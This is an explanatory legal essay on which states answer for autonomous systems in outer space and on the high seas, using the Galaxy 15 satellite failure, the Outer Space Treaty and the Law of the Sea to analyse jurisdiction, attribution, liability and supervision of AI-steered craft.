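# Governing autonomous systems where no authority can physically intervene: outer space, the high seas, Antarctica and advanced AI

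## Jurisdiction, responsibility and liability where no state governs

Outer space and the high seas belong to no state, and the states that dispute ownership of Antarctica have agreed to set the dispute aside. Lawyers call a place that belongs to no state an area beyond national jurisdiction, though the term fits Antarctica only loosely. Satellites, uncrewed ships and underwater robots now work in all three regions, often where no official could reach them. Governing these machines means settling which state answers for each one, who supervises it, who may stop it and who pays for any damage it causes. States wrote the main treaties on these questions between the 1950s and the 1980s, mostly with crews or ground controllers in mind. Older general rules underlie the treaties and cover what a state may do outside its borders and when it must answer for what somebody else has done.

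### Galaxy 15 and the degrees of being out of reach

On 5 April 2010, Intelsat's television satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands and sending data on its condition. It was in the geostationary belt, about 35,786 kilometres above the equator, where satellites orbit at the same rate as the Earth turns and so appear stationary from the ground. Satellites there need regular corrections because the Earth's uneven gravity pulls them east or west. Without corrections, Galaxy 15 began to drift east. Its transmitters still worked, as did the equipment that kept its solar panels facing the Sun. In *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident*, a briefing for the United Nations committee on outer space, Weeden (2011) compared the satellite to an open microphone because it rebroadcast any signal in its frequency band that reached it.

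Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to try to move Galaxy 15 or switch off its payload, according to The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010). Intelsat then tried a stronger signal, meant to overload the power system. Neither worked, and by early May Galaxy 15 was too close to another satellite, AMC 11, for Intelsat to risk further attempts. AMC 11 carried channels for cable systems across the United States. Its owner, SES, planned to bring a second satellite alongside and pass the traffic back and forth between the two while Galaxy 15 went by. Between May and December, other satellites made 15 such defensive manoeuvres.

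Galaxy 15 accepted commands again after it ran out of power. The spinning wheels that hold such a satellite steady gradually take up momentum until they can absorb no more. When that happened, Galaxy 15 lost its lock on the Sun, its battery drained and its command unit reset. Intelsat had expected this in the summer, but it happened in December, on the 23rd according to Weeden and to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*, or on the 17th according to Clark (2011), *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie*. Investigators traced the fault to a static discharge that had upset the satellite's software. An Intelsat vice president told reporters that the flybys had "very little, if any, impact on service". That may be fair for television, but Weeden recorded a brief outage on 6 December in the satellite feed that carried weather data to the US National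 Weather Service.

Nobody could have physically reached Galaxy 15 after its launch in 2005. For more than four years this hardly mattered, because the satellite responded to its controllers' commands. Most working satellites do. When a satellite responds, a legal order to its operator is nearly as effective as boarding it, because the operator can carry out the order by sending a command.

Governing an autonomous system is harder when commands arrive late or only at intervals. A radio signal takes between three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a robot under sea ice may have no radio contact until it returns to open water. An order to the operator still works, but only at the next contact. Until then, the machine's behaviour depends on what its builders put into it.

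From April to December 2010, Intelsat's satellite Galaxy 15 did not respond to commands. A court order against Intelsat would have achieved nothing, because the company was already trying everything a court could have demanded. Intelsat wrote a software patch that switches the payload off after 21 days without commands, and sent it to its other satellites of the same type in October, while Galaxy 15 was still out of control. If the same failure happened again and the timer still worked, the payload would run for three weeks instead of nearly nine months.

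### Making rules, trying cases and enforcing

A state's jurisdiction, or legal authority, comes in three kinds. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to make rules, adjudicative jurisdiction the authority to decide cases, and enforcement jurisdiction the authority to secure compliance, for instance by boarding, seizure or arrest. Distance limits enforcement far more than the other two. A parliament can require its companies to fit every satellite with a shutdown timer, and a court can hear a dispute about a collision in orbit, without anyone leaving the country.

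The governing case arose in 1926, when a French ship, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish vessel on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals. Turkey put a French officer on trial, and the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, found for Turkey in 1927 on its president's casting vote. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) draws from the judgment the rules that still apply. The court limited enforcement strictly, holding that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" in another state's territory without permission from a treaty or custom, but it left states wide discretion to make rules and try cases.

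Kamminga thinks the court stated that second point too broadly. State practice suggests that a state needs a sufficient connection with the events it regulates or judges. The connection may be the actor's nationality (companies, ships and aircraft have nationality too), the victim's nationality, a threat to the state's essential interests, or substantial effects on its territory. For a few grave crimes, such as genocide, a state needs no connection. These grounds overlap, none automatically makes a claim of jurisdiction lawful, and governments tend to pick the one that suits their policy. Still, a state that wants to regulate its own company's satellite will rarely have trouble finding a ground.

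So a state's rules and judgments can apply beyond its borders, but it can normally enforce them only within its own territory. If the people who run a machine live there, the state can fine the company, freeze its accounts or arrest its directors to compel them to send a command to a machine that officials cannot reach. This works only as well as the link between operator and machine. Galaxy 15's operator could not have complied until the satellite reset.

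### Three regions without an accepted sovereign

The *Lotus* judgment protects the territory of other states. Orbits belong to no state, but that alone does not entitle a state to seize any object it can reach there. Treaties divide authority over people and craft differently in each of the three regions.

Outer space has no agreed lower limit, though people often put it at an altitude of about 100 kilometres. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from owning any part of space and keeps a spacecraft under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. Visits are rare and expensive, but radio contact is usually good, so the typical system there is out of physical reach but still responds to commands.

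The high seas are the waters beyond the zones of coastal states. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship there is in principle subject to its flag state, the state whose nationality it has. Another vessel can often reach an uncrewed ship within a few days, and in those cases the obstacle is permission more than distance. Underwater vehicles are harder to contact and may report only when they surface.

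Seven states claim territory in Antarctica. Three of the claims overlap, and most other states recognise none of the seven. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze this disagreement without resolving it. No territorial authority is generally accepted, so states rely largely on jurisdiction over their own nationals and expeditions. Sea ice and darkness close much of the continent to visitors for months each year, and a robot beneath an ice shelf can be beyond the reach of both people and radio.

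### Responsibility and liability

International lawyers distinguish responsibility from liability, though everyday English uses the words almost interchangeably. State responsibility is a state's duty to answer for its own breach of international law. Liability is the duty to pay for damage, and it can arise without any breach.

A state can be liable for damage without being responsible for a breach of international law. Suppose a state builds and runs a satellite carefully, but after an unforeseeable fault a fragment falls through a factory roof in another country. The state has broken no rule and bears no responsibility, but it must still pay for the roof. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state (one that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it) is absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground.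 Now suppose the same state uses a satellite to jam a neighbour's broadcasts, in breach of a treaty between them. It bears responsibility even if the neighbour has lost no money. It must stop, offer assurances against repetition if circumstances call for them, and make good any injury it caused.

Liability without fault is the exception. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, treats the space convention as one of the limited cases in which states have accepted such liability by treaty. Elsewhere, a victim usually has to show first that the conduct was a state's own, and then that the state broke a rule.

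### When conduct counts as a state's own

Lawyers call this last step attribution. The rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles from the United Nations body that codifies international law. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely accept them as a statement of customary international law.

Under article 4, whatever a state organ such as a ministry, court, navy or town council does in that capacity is an act of the state. Article 5 extends this to bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm with police powers in a port, but only when they are using those powers. In both cases the conduct counts as the state's even if the organ or body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions (article 7). Under article 8, the conduct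 of private persons counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under article 11, a state can make conduct its own afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it.

Most of the argument has been about how much control article 8 requires. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but responsible for the rebels' acts only where it had taken part in them or directed them. The rebels' general dependence on American support was not enough. This test is known as "effective control". The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test, "overall control", in the case of Duško Tadić. The International Law Commission (2001), in its commentary, played down the conflict, reasoning that the tribunal was trying an individual and had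 a different legal question before it. *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war* (Massingham and Stephens) describes effective control as the prevailing standard.

Galaxy 15's drift cannot be attributed to a state on any of these grounds. Intelsat is a company and was selling a commercial service. One payload on the satellite served the US Federal Aviation Administration, but providing capacity to a public agency does not amount to exercising public authority. No state ordered or controlled the drift, and none adopted it as its own. Intelsat's nationality is not enough either, because otherwise every state would be responsible for everything its citizens and companies did. A licence makes no difference under article 8, since general oversight of a business is not control over the particular act.

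That is the usual legal position for a private company's machine, at sea or elsewhere. Article 55 allows special rules to displace the general ones, and the Outer Space Treaty contains such a rule for private activity in space.

### Due diligence

Even if the company's conduct is not attributable to the state, the state may have breached a duty of its own. Customary law obliges every state to ensure that activities within its jurisdiction and control do not harm other states or areas beyond national control. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state is judged by whether it took reasonable measures to prevent harm, regardless of the result. According to Chesterman's summary of the case law, the effort required depends on the nature of the activity, the scientific knowledge at the time and the state's capabilities.

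The standard therefore changes over time. In 2010 a regulator could have argued that nobody had seen a failure like Galaxy 15's, which The Space Review called the first of its kind. A regulator that approved a similar satellite with no automatic shutdown today would find that harder to excuse, because both the failure and a cheap remedy are now known.

A state that has done what diligence requires is not responsible for accidents, or even for malicious acts by rogue operators. Its remaining duty is to notify states that may be harmed, though Chesterman notes that in a catastrophe a warning might not be enough. Suppose a diligent state had supervised Intelsat in 2010. The company told its competitors about the problem and worked with them for months, and it is difficult to see what more the state could have required once the company had lost contact with its satellite. The owner of a disrupted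 service would have had no claim against that state under the general law.

Rohit Gupta, in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), relies on due diligence to hold states responsible for harm by fully autonomous systems, but acknowledges its weaknesses. A state can plead that it did its best, or that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque system would do. It can also invoke *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to perform the duty. Gupta expects these defences to succeed usually, if the state can at least point to domestic regulation.

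This may concede too much on *force majeure*. Under Article 23, a state cannot use the defence if it helped to bring the situation about or assumed the risk of it. A state that approves a machine knowing that nobody will be able to reach it has arguably assumed that risk. Gupta's other worry is harder to answer. The usual definition of transboundary harm requires physical consequences. A hole in a factory roof plainly qualifies, but the loss of a few hours of weather data might not.

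### Autonomy, and why software has no standing

Galaxy 15 was out of control but not autonomous; it kept transmitting because nothing switched it off. Lawyers and engineers commonly call a system autonomous if it chooses its actions within its task without a human approving each one, as a survey robot does when it picks its own route around an iceberg. Such a system need not be conscious, and it can still have an owner. Autonomy is also distinct from how easily people can reach a machine, although the two are related. A machine in contact with its operators only once a week has to make many decisions without them, so machines that are hard to reach tend to be more autonomous. If a machine has learned its behaviour from data, even the people who built it may be unable to explain or predict what it does.

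The rules of attribution do not recognise an autonomous system as an actor. A legal analysis in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) restates the principle that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts whether or not they involve artificial intelligence. But Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, finds that the International Law Commission's terms for those who can act (organs, persons, groups and entities) all presuppose human beings. A state therefore cannot be responsible for harm that does not start with a human act or omission. Software cannot itself breach international law or represent a state.

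This creates a problem when the person nominally in charge has no real influence over the outcome. Boutin proposes looking instead at the earlier conduct of those who designed the system, bought it or decided to deploy it. A commander's decision to deploy a system without checking its reliability is itself an act for which a state can be held responsible.

Gupta objects that Boutin bases attribution on causation, an approach the commission's commentary rejects, and that she excuses the state when a fully autonomous system goes beyond its mandate. The legal scholar Jaemin Lee has suggested counting the AI system itself as an "organ" or "entity", but Gupta finds no support for this in the existing articles. Chesterman sees less of a problem because he reads article 5 as covering AI systems that government agencies and their contractors use, even when a system departs from its intended protocols.

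The disagreement matters little for most government machines, because an official deployed the machine and the official's conduct counts as the state's. It would matter if a government system did something that nobody who approved it could have anticipated. What governments would accept in such a case is unknown. In 2022, Massingham and Stephens found no state practice on whether or how an autonomous act by a space object would be attributed to a state.

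## Which state answers for a system in outer space

Under the general rules, Galaxy 15's drift was not the conduct of any state. The space treaties fill much of that gap by connecting each satellite to states in three ways. A state can be responsible for the satellite's activity, have jurisdiction and control over the satellite itself, or count as having launched it, which makes the state liable for damage. A state that builds, launches and runs its own satellite has all three roles. For a commercial satellite, the roles can fall to different states, and a sale in orbit can separate them further.

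A government trying to establish which state answers for a satellite would normally start with the United Nations register of space objects. An entry lists the state that registered the satellite and the launching states, but it may omit the operator. The operator's nationality and location usually determine which state is responsible for what the satellite does, so the government also has to find out who operates it and from where.

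### Responsibility for private activity

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out (UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, *International Space Law*, 2025). States must ensure that these activities comply with the treaty, and private activities need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

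Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty departs from the ordinary rules of attribution, under which a private company's conduct seldom counts as the state's. Suppose a company's satellite keeps forcing another country's satellite to move out of its way. Under the general law, the injured state would have to show either that the conduct was attributable to the company's home state or that the home state had failed in its duty of diligence. Under Article VI, it would have to show only that running the satellite was a national activity. *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report by a working group of the International Institute of Space Law that does not represent the institute's formal position, concludes that Article VI removes the attribution problem.

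The injured state must still point to a rule that the activity broke. One candidate is Article IX, which requires states to act with due regard to each other's interests and to consult before an activity that could cause harmful interference. In the case of Galaxy 15, Article VI would have supplied the missing attribution to a state, but Intelsat's cooperation with its competitors would have made it hard to prove a lack of due regard.

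Some writers read Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty more narrowly, holding that a state answers for private activity only so far as it must ensure compliance with the treaty itself. According to the International Institute of Space Law, most of the literature favours full responsibility. The two readings may differ less than they appear to, because Article III requires space activities to comply with international law in general. If a company broke another rule of international law binding on its state, the state would probably be in breach on either reading.

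The drafters adopted this unusual rule when few besides governments could reach orbit. The space lawyer Frans von der Dunk, in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, attributes the rule largely to their assumption that only a few states would have the technology and the means to limit its risks. Commercial providers now account for 70% of launches worldwide, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds*, and in 2025 a rocket went up every 28 hours.

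Article VI also suits autonomous systems better than the general rules do. On Boutin's reading, the general rules presuppose a human act. Article VI refers to activities, and a company's running of a satellite is an activity whether an engineer or a program chooses each manoeuvre, so a state would struggle to argue that a manoeuvre fell outside the article because software chose it.

### Four ways to be a launching state

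The Registration Convention of 1975 and the Liability Convention both define a launching state as one that launches a space object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility from which it is launched. One launch can therefore have several launching states. If a ministry in one country buys a launch from another country's space agency, and the rocket takes off from a third country's coast, all three countries are launching states. Each remains a launching state permanently and is liable for damage under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty.

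Territory is usually easy to establish, although a launch from a floating platform may involve the ship's flag, its owner's nationality and the nationality of the launch team. It is harder to agree on which state "procures" a launch. Writers have variously proposed the state that pays for it, requests it or benefits from it, or the state whose nationals order it. Officials from Spanish-speaking countries told the UN's researchers that their version of the convention has *promueva*, or "promotes", where the English has "procures", and the convention makes the two texts equally authentic.

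During the negotiation of the 1972 Liability Convention, the United States proposed a stricter test, under which a launching state would be one that "actively and substantially participates" in a launch. Japan took this to mean sharing in the decision to launch and in a substantial part of the project, and added that manufacturing the object, or helping technically to make it, would not be enough. By analogy, a state whose company only wrote a satellite's steering software would not be a launching state. A working group of the International Institute of Space Law describes a case in which an AI system decides that a new satellite is needed, orders it and buys the launch. It is unclear whether the state using that system has procured the launch, and the working group suggests that states settle the question in national legislation.

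### Registration, jurisdiction and control

The launching state must enter the object in a national register. If there are several launching states, they must agree which of them will register it. That state becomes the state of registry, and under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty it "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object". Its law applies to the object much as a flag state's law applies to a ship. If the object or a piece of it comes down in another country, the finder must return it to the state of registry.

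The state of registry must also send the United Nations, "as soon as practicable", the names of the launching states, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic features of the orbit, and the object's general function. The convention does not require the operator's name or any information about software, so an entry may not show whether a satellite chooses its own manoeuvres or needs a command for each one.

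UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023) describes how states choose the registering state, based on questionnaires and interviews with 46 states and the European Space Agency. Many of them register a satellite if they, or a body under their jurisdiction, "have their hands on the joystick". One country used to apply that test literally, but changed its law so that the test is now authority over whoever holds the joystick. An interviewee described this as a move from a technical criterion to a legal one. The newer test works better for autonomous satellites because, even if software does the steering, a company has usually deployed it, and a state can have authority over that company.

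Countries with launch sites are often reluctant to register foreign customers' satellites, since they have no say in how the customers run them. A few have done so as a last resort, to prevent an "orphan satellite" that no state has registered. The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008) encourage registration by the state responsible for the satellite's operation under Article VI. If states follow that advice, the same state initially has both responsibility for the satellite and jurisdiction over it. But the resolution is not binding, and the rule that only a launching state can register a satellite still applies.

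### Unregistered satellites and sales in orbit

By November 2023, states and companies had launched almost 17,000 satellites, and the UN had registrations for 15,550, leaving roughly one in twelve unregistered. Some of these registrations were probably late, since states interpret "as soon as practicable" to mean anything from days to years, and 35% of all satellites had been launched in the previous three years. Other unregistered satellites belonged to states outside the convention. Ten of the 46 states in UNOOSA's study had not joined it, though any UN member may register satellites voluntarily under a 1961 General Assembly resolution.

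An unregistered satellite has no state of registry, so Article VIII gives no state jurisdiction over it. The operator's state is still responsible under Article VI and can still give orders to a company on its territory. The launching states are still liable, because their liability comes from the launch rather than from registration. The first difficulty is identifying the object. If an unknown object causes damage or looks dangerous, the Registration Convention obliges other parties, especially those with tracking equipment, to help identify it as far as feasible. Tracing it to a launch site would then reveal at least one launching state.

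Sales in orbit cause a different problem, because the convention's drafters did not foresee them. The buyer's state can become the state of registry only if it was already a launching state, so registration cannot always follow ownership. A sale also does not always transfer control. One official told the UN's researchers that a satellite may be sold while the same people keep operating it, and that in the official's own country only effective control matters.

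States have improvised different ways of handling the transfer of a satellite to a foreign buyer. Some delete the satellite from their register. At least one of them first requires its operator to provide a letter in which the buyer promises that the buyer's state will register the satellite and notify the UN. If that state cannot register it, the deletion leaves the satellite without a state of registry. Other states accept that the seller's state remains the state of registry. Some buyers' states keep a supplementary register of satellites that their companies operate but that they did not launch, which records the connection without giving them jurisdiction under Article VIII. One state was surprised to learn of a transfer and was still discussing how to respond when the researchers contacted it.

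The UN General Assembly suggests that when a space object changes owner or operator, the state of registry and the state now responsible for the activity jointly report the date of the change, the new owner or operator, and any new position or function. If there is no state of registry, the responsible state can report alone. Other governments can use the report to find out whom to contact, but it does not transfer jurisdiction from one state to another.

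### Whether writing the AI is a national activity

The treaty does not define "national activities". Von der Dunk writes that the term is usually understood to cover activities from a state's territory and activities of its nationals, including companies, and arguably also activities involving space objects it has registered. A minority of writers would leave the definition to each country's own law. That would let a government avoid responsibility by defining the term narrowly, which may explain why most writers look to the treaty instead.

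An activity "in outer space" is also hard to define, because most of the people involved are on the ground. An engineer presses a button in one country and a satellite turns thousands of kilometres above another. Von der Dunk argues that the law can make sense of remotely controlled spacecraft only if it treats the button press and its effect as one activity. But if the satellite turns automatically, there may be no button press, and the last relevant human act could be the operator's decision to switch the software on, or a developer's decision, years earlier and in another country, about how to train it.

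Wedenig and Nelson (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* that the developer's state could be responsible under Article VI. They find the article's wording open enough to include that state, and they consider it generally best placed to control and supervise the development of the software. They suggest that few governments seem aware that promoting an AI industry at home might make them responsible for events in orbit.

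The main argument against them is that AI is another satellite component, like solar panels, cameras and thrusters, and that making such components is ordinary industrial work on Earth. The developer may know little about the particular mission and have no control over the satellite, while the operator chooses the mission and can manage its risks.

The comparison works well for a developer that delivers a trained model and never touches it again. Like a company that sells a camera, it has usually finished its work before launch. The comparison works less well for a developer that sends updates during the flight, or runs the model on its own servers while the satellite is using it. This is closer to running a ground station, which the International Institute of Space Law accepts is likely to count as a national activity in outer space.

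*Artificial Intelligence and State Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty*, a 2018 paper by the American lawyer George Anthony Long, compares two older readings of Article VI that differ on which activities it covers. The space lawyer Bin Cheng includes associated activities "both before and after" the events in space, which could easily include training the model. Michael Mineiro reads the article more narrowly and includes work on Earth only if it relates directly to something happening in space at the same time. His reading would leave out training before launch but include an update sent to a working satellite. It seems easier to apply, since it makes a state responsible while its company can still affect the satellite.

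### Which state is the "appropriate" one

Article VI makes "States Parties" responsible, in the plural, but assigns supervision to "the appropriate State Party", in the singular. Several states can be responsible for parts of the same mission, but the singular seems to imply that one state can be singled out to supervise, and the treaty gives no test for identifying it. Most writers think the term covers at least the state with jurisdiction over the space object. This reading stops working when a sale leaves jurisdiction in one country and the operator in another.

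The International Institute of Space Law's working group considered a communications satellite operated by one state, with AI developed and maintained by a company in a second, a cloud server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. The group could not agree on which state would be responsible, and called for further research in its report. One member argued that the developer's state could be responsible if developing software for use in space is a national activity, because that state is likely to be the only one able to supervise maintenance and updates. Others preferred the state that deploys and actually controls the satellite over one that only hosts the servers.

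The second view is the safer guide for now, because if every state whose companies contributed code or computing power had to supervise the system, each could assume that another was doing so. The operating state cannot inspect a foreign developer without help, but it can require its company to choose a supplier that accepts audits or to keep a way of switching the AI off, and it can refuse permission if the company does neither.

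### Whether Article VIII is a duty or a power

Long addresses a different problem, whether a state may let software control a satellite at all. Article VIII says the state of registry "shall retain" control, and Long reads this as an obligation. A state that lets a machine make the decisions may therefore have given up control that the treaty requires it to keep.

Long sees a gap in other parts of the law. If a satellite's software learned from experience and then made a harmful choice, no person made that choice, and it may be impossible to attribute it to a state. Long does not think that deploying the satellite is enough by itself to create responsibility, because such a rule would hold back the technology. The injured state could instead complain to the state of registry that it had failed to keep control of the satellite. But Long notes that states could avoid this obligation by no longer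 registering intelligent satellites.

That escape is narrower than Long suggests. The Outer Space Treaty does not require registration, but the Registration Convention does, and a party that stopped registering its satellites would breach it. States outside the convention could stop registering theirs, but they would give up their jurisdiction under Article VIII of the treaty and the right to have fallen objects returned to them as the state of registry. The point about deployment is also weaker than it appears. If a rule would slow a technology down, governments have a reason to change it, but the rule may still be part of existing law.

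Von der Dunk describes Article VIII differently, as a power that lets states extend their jurisdiction to objects they have registered. On this reading, it is mainly useful for crewed spacecraft, which have people on board for the law to govern. For an uncrewed satellite, a state can do more through its ordinary jurisdiction over operators on its territory.

The word "shall" supports Long's reading, but the consequences of a strict duty support von der Dunk's. If a state had to keep working control of every object on its register, it would be in breach whenever a satellite ran out of fuel or stopped responding, as Galaxy 15 did, and for every fragment of debris. The governments of 1967, whose own spacecraft failed regularly, are unlikely to have meant to promise that.

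On an intermediate reading, Article VIII requires a state to keep legal authority over the satellite, but not to guarantee that the satellite will respond to commands. This reading fits the approach of the country that changed its legal test from who operates the controls to who has authority over the operator. Autonomous steering would then be compatible with Article VIII as long as somebody under the state's authority remained in charge of the system.

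Long ultimately relies on Article VI, which provides a stronger argument. A state that must authorise and continuously supervise a private satellite cannot treat the satellite's behaviour as no one's responsibility. Long thinks this duty strongly implies that humans must oversee or approve at least some of the satellite's decisions. The space lawyers Martin and Freeland also expect human intervention to be needed after the initial programming. Long adds that a claim for breach of Article VI could include economic losses that the Liability Convention leaves out.

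The treaty requires the state to supervise the activity, but it doesn't require a person to approve every manoeuvre, which would often be impractical for a spacecraft near Mars. The state can supervise by checking how the system performs and having the company correct it. If the state approved a system once and neither the state nor the company examined it again, that would be hard to reconcile with "continuing" supervision.

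### One satellite and four states

Suppose a developer in state A trains a model to steer satellites. A company in state B buys a licence for the model, installs it in its own satellite and orders a launch from state C. Three years later it sells the satellite to a company in state D, which then controls it from its own premises. All four states are parties to both treaties.

Before the sale, B is responsible under Article VI because its company runs the satellite from its territory. C is a launching state because the rocket left from there. B is very probably one too, because its company ordered the launch, although the meaning of "procures" is disputed. B and C have to agree which of them registers the satellite, and the General Assembly's advice points to B. If they follow it, B also has jurisdiction and control over the satellite. C remains responsible for the launch because it took place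 on its territory, but has no continuing part in operating the satellite.

The sale makes D responsible for the operation. Under most of the tests writers have proposed, D also becomes the appropriate state to supervise it. B and C remain the only launching states, so D cannot register the satellite, and B keeps jurisdiction over it even though a foreign company now owns and runs it. Von der Dunk thinks it arguable that a state's national activities include those of the space objects it has registered. If they do, B shares responsibility with D.

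| State | Responsible for the operation | Jurisdiction and control | Launching state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, home of the developer | Disputed; more likely if the developer still updates or runs the model | No | No, if supplying software is not procuring a launch |
| B, home of the seller | Possibly, while the satellite is on its register | Yes | Very probably |
| C, place of launch | No | No | Yes |
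| D, home of the buyer | Yes | No | No |

The International Institute of Space Law's working group recommends that liability pass to the new operator along with ownership, because the operator is best placed to manage the risks. The two companies can arrange that by contract, and D can promise to reimburse B and C. But the treaties make launching states liable to the victim, and a private sale cannot change that, so B and C could have to pay for damage caused by a satellite they no longer supervise.

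Suppose the model starts steering the satellite too close to one belonging to a fifth state. That state would find B in the UN register, but it would find D there only if someone had reported the sale. D can order its company to override the model. B has jurisdiction over the satellite, but B's company can no longer command it. If the fault lies in the model and only the developer can correct it, D needs help from A. A can give the developer orders because the company is on its territory, even if Article VI does not make A responsible. In that case, though, A would have no clear duty under the article to do so.

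B has most influence before the sale, while its company still needs B's permission or cooperation. B can insist that the buyer be able to override the model, and that D agree to supervise the satellite and report the change to the UN. B and D can also agree on how B will use its remaining jurisdiction, for example that it will act at D's request. The Registration Convention mentions such agreements only between launching states, but it does not forbid B from making one with D.

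## Which state answers for a system on the high seas

In the last example, states B and D had to share authority over a satellite because only a launching state can register one. Ships have no such rule, so the new owner of an uncrewed ship could have moved it from B's register to D's, giving D authority over both the ship and the company running it. The owner could also have chosen the register of a fifth country with no other connection to the ship. More than half of the world's shipping tonnage is on registers that allow this. It is therefore usually easy to find out which state answers for a ship, but harder to tell whether that state has any practical control over its operators.

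### The flag state's authority and duties

Article 87 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea opens the high seas to all states for uses including navigation, fishing and scientific research. States must exercise these freedoms with "due regard" for each other's interests. Since Article 89 bars every state from claiming sovereignty there, the state whose flag a ship flies is responsible for keeping order on board.

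Under Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each state decides which ships may have its nationality, though there must be a "genuine link" between the ship and the state. Under Article 92, a ship may fly only one flag and, apart from a few exceptions such as piracy, is subject to its flag state's exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas. It cannot change flag during a voyage except after a real transfer of ownership or a change of registry. Article 94 requires the flag state to keep effective control over how its ships are run, including their technical condition and the treatment of their crews. Among other things, the state must keep a register, have surveyors inspect its ships, ensure each has a qualified master, and hold an inquiry after a serious accident.

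The flag state's exclusive jurisdiction matters most for enforcement. *Legal framework*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, sets out the usual reading, which is that other states may make rules for events on a foreign ship if they have a connection with those events, but only the flag state may board or seize the ship. So if a Norwegian company ran an uncrewed ship under the Liberian flag, Norway could still regulate the company and fine it in Norway.

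The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has no equivalent of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes a state responsible for private activity as if it were the state's own. If a privately owned uncrewed ship keeps forcing other vessels off course, that alone does not put the flag state in breach. The injured state has to show that the flag state failed to exercise the control that Article 94 requires.

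### What the genuine link requires

The convention does not define the genuine link or set a penalty for lacking one. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court set up under the convention, first dealt with the question in the case of the *Saiga*, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinea had arrested the ship after it sold fuel to fishing boats off the Guinean coast. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator and so could not control the ship.

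The tribunal rejected this in 1999. ITLOS's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999* (1999) describes the ruling as the tribunal's first judgment on the merits of a case. The tribunal relied partly on drafting history. In 1956 the International Law Commission had proposed making a genuine link a condition for other states to recognise a ship's nationality, but governments left that condition out of the 1958 treaty from which Article 91 derives. The tribunal concluded that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states perform their duties better, and gives other states no ground for challenging a registration. Under Article 94, a state that doubts a flag state's control over a ship can report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate.

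Guinea-Bissau tried a similar argument after confiscating the *Virginia G*, a Panamanian-flagged ship that had been refuelling foreign fishing vessels off its coast. Neither the owner nor any of the crew was Panamanian. In its 2014 judgment, *M/V "Virginia G"*, ITLOS again held that a state does not need a prior link with a ship before granting it nationality. It held that "genuine link" means the state must exercise effective control over the ship after registering it, so that the ship operates according to generally accepted international rules. On this view, the link depends on the state's conduct after registration, and the owner's nationality matters little.

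The tribunal required little proof that Panama controlled the ship. It cited Panama's conditions for registration, the ship's technical certificates and an annual safety inspection that Panama had delegated to a private organisation, and saw no reason to doubt that control. An uncrewed ship with a certified hull and engine might pass the same test even if nobody had examined the software that steers it. Article 94 requires the flag state to follow generally accepted international rules, but hardly any exist yet for navigation software.

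Another part of the judgment suits uncrewed ships better. The tribunal treated the ship, its cargo, its crew, its owner and everyone involved in its operations as a single unit linked to the flag state, whatever their nationalities. A person steering the ship from an office in a third country would presumably belong to that unit. The flag state could then bring a claim on that person's behalf, though it could not arrest them without the third country's help.

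### Open registries

A registry is open if it accepts ships with foreign owners and requires little or no connection with the country. Critics call such flags "flags of convenience". The world's three largest registries are all open. According to *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a collection of statistics from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, Liberia's ships could carry 447 million tons at the start of 2026, Panama's 350 million and the Marshall Islands' 318 million. Together that is about 45% of the world fleet's capacity of 2.5 billion tons.

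Estimates of the share of the global merchant fleet under open registries vary. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping institute ISL, counts the ten largest open registries. The legal scholar Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, puts the share above 70%, citing earlier UNCTAD figures. The difference probably comes from which registries each source counts as open.

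Open registries grew after the Second World War by offering shipowners lower taxes and lighter regulation. Trade unions objected that these registries could not properly supervise safety or working conditions on ships that might never visit the country of registration. The record of the big registries has weakened that objection. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each showed a potential weakness on at most one of 19 criteria. The International Chamber of Shipping, which compiles the table, represents shipowners, but its criteria include port inspection results and treaty ratifications, which anyone can check.

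Cavalcanti de Mello Filho explains that a small country can supervise its ships through a registry that works from a few offices in shipping centres, hires classification societies (private bodies that inspect ships against technical standards) and strikes off ships that fall short. A small state could supervise uncrewed ships in the same way, by paying experts to test the navigation software. The threat of striking a ship off is a good way to put pressure on its owner, but carrying it out does little to control a ship already at sea. An uncrewed ship that lost its flag in mid-ocean could continue on its programmed course, with no state responsible for supervising it.

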